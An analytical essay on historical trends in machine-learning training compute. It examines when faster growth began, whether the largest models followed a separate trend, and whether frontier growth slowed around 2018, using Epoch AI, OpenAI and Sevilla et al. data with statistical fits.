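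Raina, Madhavan and Ng then achieved much larger gains. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), they cut the training time for a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. Comparable networks in other papers of the time had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. In the 2009 tests, a graphics card processed examples 12 to 72 times as fast as ordinary processors, and the speedup was greatest for the largest networks.

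Their network had more parameters than AlexNet, but it needed much less compute. A day on one card is an eleventh of AlexNet's GPU time, and AlexNet's cards were faster.

Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of graphics card to train networks that recognise handwritten digits. They tried up to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output), while AlexNet had eight layers in all. Their best network had 12 million parameters and took 114.5 hours to train. The paper gives enough detail for an estimate of its compute. At the top speed they report, 5 × 10^9 parameter updates per second, and with six operations per update, the total is

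5 × 10^9 × 114.5 × 3,600 × 6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

AlexNet took about 40 times as much compute as the digit network. But the digit network was already about 60 times above Sevilla and colleagues' slow trend line, which had reached 2 × 10^14 FLOP by the end of 2009. The graphics card made its training 40 times faster. The same number of hours on an ordinary processor would have come to about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, close to the slow trend line.

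One network cannot establish when the faster growth began, because models before 2010 typically lay about 30-fold above or below the trend line. Still, the calculation shows how a graphics card could put a small academic project above the old trend two years before AlexNet. OpenAI's addendum appears to include this network in the slow first era, labelled as the one that broke the record on MNIST, the standard test for digit recognition.

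The evidence on performance is more mixed. Sevilla and colleagues describe the MNIST results of Cireşan's team in 2010 and 2011 as substantial improvements. The 2010 network lowered the best error rate from 0.39% to 0.35%, or four fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits, a much smaller margin than AlexNet's on ImageNet. Other examples are stronger. A neural language model by Mikolov and colleagues beat all its competitors on a test based on the *Wall Street Journal* in 2010, and deep networks from Cireşan's team won a traffic-sign recognition competition before AlexNet appeared.

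Speech recognition also turned to deep learning before image recognition did. At a 2009 workshop, Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton argued that the field needed deep networks to overcome its remaining problems. By 2012, four leading speech laboratories had published a joint paper saying they expected major advances from deep networks. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that speech researchers came to accept deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

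This history shows that deep learning on GPUs worked by 2010, but it does not support Sevilla and colleagues' claim that the practice was "already common". They name only a handful of projects, and Cireşan and colleagues asked in 2010 why there was no literature on training really big plain networks. OpenAI's description of the years before 2012 seems closer to the truth about how widely researchers used GPUs.

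### New methods and faster growth

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the adoption of deep learning and the start of faster growth in training compute as one event. Sevilla and colleagues' appendix mostly concerns the adoption of deep learning. The number of layers in a network, a competition win and the opinions of speech researchers are evidence about methods, not compute.

The change of methods came at different times in different fields. It reached speech recognition before 2012 and image classification in 2012 and 2013. Object detection, translation and question answering followed, according to Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes an alternative to GPUs for training larger networks, which was to spread the work over many ordinary machines.

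Compute could also have grown for different reasons at different times. Thompson and colleagues regard the move to GPUs as the turning point and put the gain in speed at 5- to 15-fold initially and more than 35-fold by 2012. The initial figure understates the early gain for deep networks, because it matches Raina and colleagues' result for a different algorithm. In any case, a developer gains from switching to a faster type of chip only once. A 35-fold increase is about five doublings, which at one every 5.6 months would sustain fast growth for less than two and a half years.

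After that, growth at the same pace depended mainly on using more chips, as OpenAI also found. Thompson and colleagues give the example of NoisyStudent, a 2019 image classifier that trained for about as long as AlexNet, but on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips instead of two GPUs.

Both dates could therefore correspond to real changes. GPUs may have raised training compute above the old trend from about 2009, and AlexNet may have led developers to pay for the growth that followed.

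### What the fitted lines show

Sevilla and colleagues fitted their data with the break in each place. The intervals in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Start of the fast period | Models before | Doubling time before | Models after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3) | 98 | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) |
| 2012 | 26 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) | 91 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) |

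The results barely differ, because moving the break by two years transfers only seven models from one line to the other. The estimated growth rates therefore depend little on the choice of date, and they can't be used to determine which date is right.

The heights of the lines are slightly more informative. If the slow trend from before 2010 had continued, it would have reached about 4 × 10^14 FLOP at the start of 2012. Including the seven models in the slow trend raises that value to 3 × 10^15 FLOP, about seven times higher. On average, those models must have used much more compute than the old trend predicted, so growth had probably sped up before AlexNet.

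Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump at the transition. With a 2010 break, the fast line starts about five times higher than the slow line ends, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With a 2012 break, the gap is about eightfold if one traces the fast line back from its end in February 2022. (The paper gives a higher starting value, which would make the gap about thirtyfold, but at the stated growth rate the line does not reach that value until about the end of 2012.)

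The fast-growth line, extended back, crosses the slow-growth line in mid-2008 if the data are split at 2010, and around the start of 2010 if they are split at 2012. If the growth rate changed without a jump in compute, it probably changed closer to 2010 than to 2012. But the crossing points are uncertain by at least a year and a half either way, so a change in 2012 remains possible.

### Whether there was a sharp break at all

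Thompson and colleagues explain the slow period by noting that the compute used for neural networks rose in step with chip performance. Computing power per dollar rose at a similar rate, so the cost of training a model stayed roughly level. By this explanation, the growth rate should have changed when researchers found much faster chips or began to spend more, though neither had to happen everywhere at once.

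The match with Moore's law is only approximate. The interval for the doubling time before 2010, 16 to 31 months, includes both common figures for Moore's law, 18 months and two years. It is also consistent with budgets having grown or shrunk somewhat during the period.

In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that growth might instead have been accelerating smoothly all along, since it was so much faster after 2010 than before. The doubling time would then have shortened gradually over the decades, and fitting two straight lines to the data would make the change look sudden.

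Sevilla and colleagues' data show no sign that growth kept accelerating after 2010. Across all their models, compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 6.7 months from 2016 to 2022. The uncertainty intervals for these doubling times overlap heavily, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown either. A bend spread over several years around 2010, followed by roughly steady growth, fits these figures better than a curve that keeps getting steeper.

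The early data are too sparse to show whether growth sped up gradually or suddenly. They cover 19 models over 58 years. If those were evenly spread, only three or four would date from the 2000s, the decade when a gradual change should have become visible. Estimates from this period may also be wrong by a factor of ten, equivalent to almost six years of growth at the slow rate.

Statisticians can estimate the date of a break with a Chow scan. They fit separate lines before and after each possible date, then choose the date where the two lines improve most on the fit of a single line. A related method by the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron also gives a confidence interval for the date, as *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series* (2017) explains.

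No one appears to have published such a test on the full compute series from the 1950s onward. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of the field, then checked that 2012 gave similar growth rates. Epoch AI later compared straight, broken and accelerating trends, but it used only data from 2010 onward, which cannot show whether growth changed in 2010.

A formal test would also show how much the uncertain date affects the growth rates. *TasteVal* (2026) ran a Chow scan on a different series, which tracks the research judgment of AI systems, and found a break in December 2025. The interval for the doubling time after the break was 2.3 to 4.8 months with that date fixed, and 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date could vary between bootstrap samples. Sevilla and colleagues calculated their intervals as if the break date were known, so those intervals are probably somewhat too narrow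 as well.

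## Whether the largest models formed a separate trend from 2015

If the largest models follow their own trend, a forecast of the next ones should use that trend alone. The choice of trend matters a great deal because, in the 2022 figures, training compute doubled about every ten months for large-scale models and about every six for the others. Sevilla and colleagues proposed the separate trend tentatively, and two years later the same group stopped using the definition behind it.

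### The case for two trends

Training compute across the whole dataset doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016. From 2016 to 2022, compute for models outside the large-scale group doubled every 6.0 months (95% interval 4.6 to 8.5), so most research seems to have continued much as before. The large-scale group begins with the first version of AlphaGo in September 2015. At the start of 2016, its fitted line was about 1,000 times higher than the line for the other models.

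The largest of these early models used far more compute than their predecessors. In the team's data, AlphaGo Master, a version from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any previous model, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much again later that year. At one doubling every six months, a 22-fold increase would have taken more than two years.

Company budgets may explain the separate trend. The team's rough cost estimates, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, were far above what earlier projects would have suggested, but they come from different people using different methods. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) applied a single method to 124 models, dividing each model's compute by the amount a dollar's worth of typical GPU hardware would deliver over two years. It put AlphaGo Zero at $1.5 million and GPT-3 at about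 $700,000. These figures are much lower, partly because the earlier estimates used public rental prices, and Epoch AI thought its own figure for AlphaGo Zero was probably too low. Even so, AlphaGo Zero cost about 5,000 times the average for its date.

Other fields besides Go also had such projects. In a smaller set of 48 models trained on Nvidia chips, Google's 2016 translation system cost about $300,000, roughly 1,300 times the average. This supports the idea that companies became willing to spend far more on a few projects around 2016.

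The same estimates are weaker evidence that the largest models remained a separate class. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero but was only about 50 times above the average. Many models costing between $100,000 and $4 million appeared between 2019 and 2022, so the gap between the AlphaGo systems and other models was filling in.

### How one cloud of points can produce two lines

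The team divided the points by height, first by eye and then with a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations. Dividing any scattered points this way produces an upper group and a lower group, whether or not they come from two different kinds of project.

Suppose that all models follow one trend and that their distances from it are normally distributed. About 22% of them will lie above the threshold, at an average of 1.34 standard deviations above the trend, and the remaining 78% will average 0.39 below it. Lines fitted to the two groups will therefore be about 1.7 standard deviations apart.

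In the 2022 dataset, one standard deviation is about 1.3 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. A single group of models with that much scatter would produce two lines 170 to 380 times apart. The two published lines were about 250 times apart in the middle of the 2016 to 2022 period, so the gap is no evidence of a separate group. It doesn't rule one out either, because two real groups would also increase the overall scatter.

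A better test is to count the models near the boundary, since there should be few if the groups are really distinct. The paper's figures allow a rough check. When the team lowered the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54, the number of large-scale models rose from 20 to 32, so twelve models lie between those values. A single normal distribution of 83 models would have about six there, so the boundary is, if anything, unusually crowded. Errors in the compute estimates could blur a narrow gap, but a twofold error moves a model by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

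If a single cloud of models is split in two and its scatter stays the same, both trend lines rise as fast as the original trend. The published lines converge because the upper one is flatter, going from about 1,000-fold apart at the start of 2016 to about 60-fold in early 2022. A single cloud would produce this pattern if its standard deviation shrank from about 1.7 orders of magnitude to 1.0. This would happen if a few extreme models came early and more developers later trained models of nearly the same size.

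The Z-score also makes early outliers stand out more, because they raise the threshold for their neighbours. If 20 hypothetical models average 10^19 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a model needs about 8 × 10^19 FLOP to count as large-scale. Adding two models of 10^23 FLOP increases both the average and the standard deviation, which raises the threshold to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Some models that would have qualified no longer do, so the upper line starts too high and rises too slowly.

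Epoch AI made a similar point in 2023, when it reused the category and added five newer models chosen by eye from the chart. It found that the cost of large-scale models had grown by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.51 for all models, and attributed the difference mainly to extreme outliers early in the series. It still thought that spending on the largest models had grown more slowly, but was more uncertain about the future. The cost estimates are weak evidence for that view because they come from dividing the same compute estimates by a smooth price trend, so they largely reproduce the trend in compute.

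### What moving the threshold shows

The team tested the category by fitting the data from 2016 to 2022 with three different thresholds.

| Threshold (Z-score) | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | 95% interval | Other models | Their doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 7.6 to 21.9 | 63 | 6.0 months | 4.6 to 8.5 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 19.5 | 57 | 6.0 months | 4.6 to 8.6 |
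| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 8.3 to 22.1 | 51 | 6.7 months | 4.9 to 9.9 |

The doubling time for large-scale models changes by little more than a month, even though the number of models counted as large-scale rises by more than half. The slower growth therefore does not depend on exactly where the team set the cutoff or how it classified the dozen or so borderline models.

Finding an upper and a lower line at every threshold doesn't show that there are two groups, because a single cloud of points would also give both lines. The three samples overlap heavily, since the 20 models that pass the highest threshold also pass the lower ones. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are in all three samples, so if they flatten the line in one, they flatten it in the others.

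Adding the borderline models to the large-scale group lengthens its doubling time, though it might be expected to shorten toward six months if those models belonged to the faster trend. Most of the borderline models, such as DALL-E and the Chinese language model PanGu-α, came out in 2019 or later. They used less compute than the large-scale models of the same years, so adding them lowers the end of the trend line. The line also fits the data less well, explaining 49% of the variation instead of 63%.

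### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Soon after the paper appeared, a reader of the team's online comparison with OpenAI's analysis argued that the AlphaGo systems accounted for much of the apparent trend. In the team's spreadsheet, AlphaGo Zero was the largest model for almost four years, until August 2021. The spreadsheet therefore put it above GPT-3, whereas the lower estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days puts it below. Five language models had passed AlphaGo Zero by the end of 2021, but the largest of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, had used only four times as much compute.

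The two Go systems therefore distorted the 2018 and 2022 analyses in opposite directions. They came at the end of OpenAI's series and made its trend steeper, but they fell in the first half of the large-scale series and made that trend flatter. The reader thought they were off-trend even among large-scale models, because DeepMind had been willing to use more compute on them than anyone had used on anything else. One of the paper's authors was sympathetic to this view and replied that including the two systems in a fit to all models left the typical slope unchanged but greatly increased the noise.

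DeepMind did train another model on this scale. A calculation posted under Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* takes AlphaStar's 12 agents, each of which trained for 44 days on 32 boards of Google's chips. At 420 × 10^12 operations per second per board and 33% utilisation, the total is

12 × 44 × 86,400 × 32 × 420 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP,

about the same as AlphaGo Zero two years earlier. That AlphaStar only matched AlphaGo Zero, after two more years, suggests how far ahead of its time the earlier system was. It also fits the idea of flagship projects, although both came from the same company.

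The clearest published evidence on the two Go systems is the team's fits to record-setting models, meaning models that used more compute than any earlier one.

| Period | Models included | Number | Fitted line (FLOP) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 | All record-setters | 7 | 6 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^18 | 7.2 months | 0.81 |
| 2016 to 2022 | With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 7 | 4 × 10^21 to 1 × 10^24 | 8.5 months | 0.66 |
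| 2016 to 2022 | Without the two | 9 | 1 × 10^21 to 1 × 10^24 | 7.5 months | 0.93 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of compute that the line explains. It rises from 66% to 93% when the team leaves out the two systems. The number of models also rises, from seven to nine, because four models that fell short of AlphaGo's record now count as records.

The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year for the trend with the two systems included, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table is more likely to be right, because the trend line rises 250-fold in about six years, which is a doubling every nine months. The interval for the doubling time runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months, so seven models with two such outliers are very weak evidence of the growth rate.

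Without the two systems, record-setting compute doubled every 7.5 months, almost the same as the 7.2 months before 2016. On this evidence the records did not grow more slowly after 2016, which undermines the most distinctive feature of the large-scale trend. (The table's upper limit for the 7.5-month estimate is a misprint, since it is only 7.1 months. The interval for the slope suggests about a year.)

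The jump between the two periods remains after the removal. The earlier line ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP and the later one begins at 10^21, more than 300 times higher. But the earlier line rises only 50-fold, which at the stated doubling time would take less than three and a half years, about half the length of the period. Growth at that rate from the line's first value in 2009 would reach about 10^20 FLOP by September 2015, which shrinks the jump to roughly tenfold. A rise in the level around 2015 or 2016 is therefore more plausible than a lasting change in the growth rate, though the size of the rise is unclear.

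Whether to exclude the two AlphaGo systems depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. Epoch AI kept them in its 2023 cost records because it reasoned that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society would probably also be among the most expensive ever trained, and that the AlphaGo systems were a precedent for such spending. In 2024 it excluded them from its preferred account of the largest models because most of their compute went into playing games to generate training data, which made them unlike most modern models.

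### Possible causes of slower growth

The team suggested four reasons why large-scale models might really have grown more slowly than the others between 2016 and 2022.

The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 made GPUs scarce and expensive. In Germany and Austria, some sold for up to three times the recommended price in 2021. An analyst reported that users who had once found idle GPUs now had to queue for them. The shortage could have limited the latest large models in the dataset, but it can't explain why nobody clearly surpassed AlphaGo Zero in 2018 or 2019.

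Engineering difficulties could have mattered throughout. Dividing the largest networks among many chips often took a dedicated team. Mistakes were also expensive to fix. OpenAI discovered only after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test material in the training data, and it could not afford to train the model again.

Budgets might also have reached a limit. One estimate put the cloud computing cost of Google's T5 language model project at $10 million, although T5 was far from the largest model of its time. Microsoft had given OpenAI $500 million in computing credits. If those credits were its whole budget and had to pay for many experiments, OpenAI could not have kept multiplying the size of its largest run for long. But in the 2023 estimates, no training run cost more than AlphaGo Zero's for about four years, so companies could have spent more without exceeding what one of them had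 already paid. A budget limit is therefore more plausible for individual developers than for the whole industry.

Companies may also have kept their largest models secret, in which case only the published record slowed.

All four explanations assume that the slowdown was real, but the fit without the two Go systems suggests that some or all of it came from the choice of models. Epoch AI's cost data also suggest this. Across all models, costs grew by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year from September 2015 to 2022, but by 0.58 when Epoch AI started the fit on 20 October 2017, after the last AlphaGo system. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the later start also drops other models and the intervals around the two estimates overlap.

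### The change of definition in 2024

In May 2024 Epoch AI replaced the Z-score rule with a ranking that selects the ten largest models by training compute at any given time. Epoch AI preferred the ranking because it was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute, and closer to what people normally mean by the frontier.

The ranking also depends less on which small models are in the database. If researchers add a hundred obscure papers from 2019, the average for that period falls and every large model from around that time gets a different Z-score, but the list of the ten largest models stays the same. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, gave this stability as the main advantage of the new rule.

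They also compared it with three other ways of choosing frontier models and measured how fast training costs grew under each. Most gave similar results, but choosing the 20% of models furthest above the overall compute trend left out many earlier models and made the cost trend flatter. That rule closely resembles the one from 2022, so the result supports the suspicion that the old category made growth look slower. The dataset from Cottier and colleagues still begins in October 2015, which they described as the start of the large-scale era.

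The new definition came with a much higher growth rate, but the published figures also cover different years.

| Definition | Data and period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score of at least 0.76 | 2022 dataset, 2016 to 2022 | 2.3× | 1.6× to 3.0× (95%) | 10.0 months |
| Z-score of at least 0.76 | 2024 dataset, 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× | 3.4× to 4.0× (90%) | 6.4 months |
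| Ten largest at release | 2024 dataset, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× (90%) | 5.0 months |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the definition, which raises the yearly growth factor from 3.7 to 5.3. The longer period and larger database raise it from 2.3 to 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, they account for a little over half of the total increase, and the definition accounts for the rest.

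The longer period matters partly because it includes the fast growth before 2016 and the jump that followed. It also puts the two Go systems near the middle of the series, where they have little effect on the slope. Under the new definition, growth from 2010 to 2024 is 5.3-fold a year with or without them. Epoch AI did not publish a figure for 2016 to 2022 that applied the old definition to the new data, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the larger database alone.

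Whether the ranking includes 5 models, 20 or any number in between, the growth rate stays between about 5.2-fold and 5.4-fold a year. This is reassuring because Epoch AI has not always used the same number on its website. In April 2025 it described frontier models there as the five largest at release, while its current database page gives the number as ten. To compare countries, Epoch AI also ranked Chinese models and all others separately and took the ten largest in each group.

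When Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest future models in 2022, it used the growth rate for all models since 2010 rather than the slower large-scale trend. The slower rate would have given much too low a forecast. The large-scale line stood at 6 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022, and at a doubling every 9.9 months it would have reached about 10^25 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, took about 50 times as much. Part of the gap arises because Grok 4 was the largest model and the line describes an average large-scale one, but the line for record-setting models was less than twice as high in early 2022. Growth may also have sped up after 2022, so the gap does not prove that the earlier slow growth was an artefact of how the models were selected.

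## Whether growth at the frontier slowed around 2018

By 2021 the largest training runs had fallen far below OpenAI's trend, as Lyzhov pointed out that year. This could have been a pause or a lasting change in the growth rate. In December 2023 Lohn used Epoch AI's data to test for a lasting change, keeping only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line, which rises less steeply after a certain date, fitted these models far better than a straight one.

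Lohn compared the straight and kinked lines using two standard measures, both of which penalize the kinked line for its extra flexibility. The chance that the straight line was better was one in fifty million by the first measure. The kinked line scored 32 points better on the second, where Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence.

Under the 10% rule, this result depends heavily on the model with the most training compute so far. If AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, later models needed at least 1.6 × 10^22 to be included. By Epoch AI's current estimates, none reached that until September 2019, so the rule leaves almost two years with no models. Epoch AI considers the rule more sensitive to outliers than its own, which selects the ten largest models at any time.

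Epoch AI ran a broader test in May 2024, using 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010. It recommended summarising recent growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year, both for notable models in general and for frontier models. But it found that the compute used for frontier models had grown faster than this until about 2018.

### Four curves and two tests

Epoch AI compared four curves, all fitted to the logarithm of compute:

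- A simple exponential is a straight line, with the same growth rate throughout.
- A kinked exponential changes its growth rate at one date, and its two parts meet there.
- A discontinuous exponential can also jump up or down at that date.
- A hyperbolic curve has a growth rate that keeps rising, so that compute would become infinite at a finite date.

A more flexible curve can nearly always pass closer to the points, so closeness alone is a poor way to choose. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges each curve for its flexibility:

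BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters in the curve, n is the number of models in the dataset, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data would be if the curve were right. A lower score is better. With 333 models, each additional parameter adds ln(333), or about 5.8 points. A kinked line needs two more parameters, a second slope and a date for the change, so it gets a lower score than a straight line only if it fits the data much better.

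A difference between two scores gives rough odds of e^(difference / 2), so six points correspond to odds of about 20 to 1. Scores can be compared only between curves fitted to the same models.

The other test, ten-fold cross-validation, directly measures how well a curve predicts. It divides the models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine, and predicts the compute of the models in the tenth. It repeats this until each group has been left out once, then averages the squared errors. A curve that fits well only by matching chance features of the data will predict the left-out models badly.

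For each curve with a break, Epoch AI chose the date that gave the lowest BIC, excluding dates that would leave fewer than ten models on either side. It then repeated the whole comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

### No clear break for notable models

For notable models, the simple exponential has the lowest BIC, at 1351.9. The hyperbolic curve has a BIC of 1354.5, the kinked curve 1358.1 and the discontinuous curve 1361.3. Their average squared errors in cross-validation are nearly the same, between 3.24 and 3.28.

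The simple curve's lead is not secure, since the kinked curve beat it in 42% of the bootstrap samples and the discontinuous curve did so in 46%. Epoch AI therefore could not rule out a change in the growth rate, though any change was probably an increase. The best-fitting kink is in December 2018, after which compute grows by a factor of 5.6 a year, compared with 4.1 for the simple curve. But the interval for the date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, and the upper limit for the later growth rate is more than 100,000-fold a year. Such implausible rates can arise when a sample puts the break so late that only a handful of models determine the second slope.

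### A slowdown among the ten largest

The results for frontier models are much clearer. Epoch AI ran the comparison with and without its two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| AlphaGo systems | Curve | BIC | Cross-validation error | Break | Growth per year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Simple | 239.3 | 0.74 | None | 5.3× throughout |
| Included | Kinked | 201.4 | 0.63 | January 2018 | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) |
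| Included | Discontinuous | 195.1 | 0.60 | June 2018 | 4.4× (3.7 to 5.3) |
| Included | Hyperbolic | 276.1 | 1.02 | None | Always rising |
| Excluded | Simple | 222.4 | 0.53 | None | 5.3× throughout |
| Excluded | Kinked | 201.5 | 0.51 | January 2018 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Excluded | Discontinuous | 203.2 | 0.54 | August 2018 | 4.8× (3.8 to 6.0) |
| Excluded | Hyperbolic | 261.6 | 0.76 | None | Always rising |

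The kinked curve scores better than the simple one by 38 points with the AlphaGo systems and by 21 without them. It also does better in every bootstrap sample in both cases. The hyperbolic curve does worst with or without these systems, so there is no sign that growth at the frontier was continually accelerating.

Taken literally, the BIC differences mean odds of about 170 million to 1 with the two systems included and 35,000 to 1 without them, so those two systems account for most of the apparent certainty. Both figures are too high, because the formula treats every model as independent evidence, while developers often release several similar models and respond to one another's releases.

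Cross-validation supports the kink less strongly. Without the AlphaGo systems, adding a kink lowers the prediction error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the intervals around those figures overlap almost entirely. In a separate analysis of Google DeepMind's largest models, Epoch AI kept the simple curve because adding a break improved the BIC but not the predictions. For the frontier as a whole, the kink does improve predictions, but only slightly.

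Epoch AI prefers the kinked curve that excludes the two AlphaGo systems, which gives growth of 4.2 times a year after the break. The interval for the date of the break runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Including the two systems lowers the kinked curve's estimate to 3.3 times a year, because the curve cannot jump and its second part has to start from the high level those systems reached. The discontinuous curve can drop to a lower level first. It fits the same data better and gives growth of 4.4 times a year, so 3.3 is probably too low.

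At the slower rate of 4.2 times a year, compute still doubles every 5.8 months, compared with every 4.3 months for frontier models from 2010 to June 2020. Epoch AI's article describes frontier growth both as having slowed and as showing no sign of slowing. The first description refers to the fall around 2018 to about the rate for notable models in general, and the second to the absence of any further fall by 2024.

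### The slowdown without AlphaGo Zero

Later revisions have made the AlphaGo systems less of a problem. In a refit of the trend for notable models, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than the older estimate of 1.6 × 10^23, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20. It doesn't explain the change there, but the new figures may leave out the compute used to play games for training data. At these values, neither system ever held the record.

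The slowdown still appears after the revision. From July 2012 to September 2016, the training compute of the largest listed model rose about 11,000-fold, or ninefold a year, ending with Google's translation system at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Over the next three years it rose only 3.3-fold, to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. It then rose 14-fold in the eight months ending with GPT-3, and grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

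This pattern looks more like a stall and a partial recovery than a single change in the growth rate. It also depends on the estimate for the translation system, which OpenAI could only place between 24 and 240 petaflop/s-days. At the lower end of that range, the record would have risen about 11-fold in those three years instead of 3.3-fold. Even that larger rise works out to 2.2-fold a year, far slower than before.

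### Why growth might have slowed

Lohn attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns. In OpenAI's tests on programming problems, a model trained for $10 million would succeed about 64% of the time and one trained for $100 million about 74%. If the same curve continued, a model trained for $1 trillion would reach only about 91%. Programmers had already reached 94.4% on that type of test by using GPT-4 more cleverly. Lohn inferred that companies were becoming reluctant to pay for larger models, and noted that users of the model repository Hugging Face mostly downloaded small ones.

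Diminishing returns do not explain well why growth would have slowed around 2018. Returns diminished smoothly, including before 2018, when the largest runs were still cheap. Lohn's argument applies better to runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but companies went on to pay for those, and Grok 4 used 24 times as much compute as GPT-4.

Lohn also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's main models, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. This pattern did not continue, as GPT-5 followed GPT-4 after about 880 days, with GPT-4.5 released in between.

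Epoch AI suggests that the years before 2018 were unusual. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with the compute already available, which it calls a "compute overhang". Once researchers saw that larger models worked better, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

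A training run of 10^22 FLOP is plausible for 2018. By the method Epoch AI used for Image GPT, a run of that size takes about 3,100 days on one V100 chip, or a month on 100 of them. But most developers before 2019 used 32-bit numbers, which V100s process about eight times more slowly, so they would have needed around 800 chips to finish in a month, and around 80,000 for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

The timing of the later growth is harder to explain. The largest listed model passed 10^22 FLOP in September 2019, and the 14-fold jump to GPT-3 followed immediately. If a shortage of large clusters had held developers back, it must have eased abruptly for at least a few companies. Epoch AI is not confident in its explanation and says it lacks enough information to identify the cause.

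### Language models reach the frontier

Much of that jump came from language models, which started far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 (June 2018), 1.9 × 10^21 for GPT-2 (February 2019) and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3 (May 2020). OpenAI thus increased the training compute of its main language model about 17,000-fold in two years, doubling it every 1.7 months.

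Training compute for notable language models as a group grew more slowly than that, rising 9.5-fold a year (90% interval: 7.4 to 12.2) from the publication of the Transformer in June 2017 to May 2024. That is a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, though the two figures cover different periods and different groups of models.

Growth at this pace is easier while a field is catching up. A developer whose model is a thousand times smaller than the largest one can use chips, software and budgets that others have already shown to work. Language model developers lost that advantage when their models became the largest of any kind.

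Epoch AI found this change among the ten largest language models at any time. In a kinked curve fitted to these models, growth slows to 5.0 times a year in June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3. The kinked curve is better than the simple curve by 15 BIC points and has a lower cross-validation error, 0.42 instead of 0.51. The relative improvement is much larger than the one the kink brings for frontier models when the AlphaGo systems are excluded.

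The date is uncertain, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. The later growth rate is also uncertain, with a range of 3.1 to 7.3 times a year. The discontinuous curve fits about equally well and gives a rate of 6.7 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively settled on 5 times a year but accepted that the data were also consistent with rates up to 7.

The trends for individual companies are similar, though the intervals are wide. Up to May 2024, the training compute of the largest models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year at OpenAI (2.5 to 10.2), 4.9 at Google DeepMind (3.8 to 6.1) and 7.1 at Meta (4.8 to 10.1). Counting only OpenAI's five main GPT models gives a factor of 10.9 a year, with an interval of 4 to 63.

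### From GPT-3 to GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 4

Epoch AI checked its summary of 4 to 5 times a year by starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and calculating how large later models should have been. GPT-4 came out 2.8 years after GPT-3, so the two rates give

3 × 10^23 × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

3 × 10^23 × 5^2.8 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls between the two. The table shows the same calculation for Google's Gemini Ultra, which came 3.5 years after GPT-3, and for Grok 4, which came 5.1 years after GPT-3. It also includes growth rates of 3 and 7.

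| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) | Grok 4, July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 4× | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 5× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 7× | 7.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

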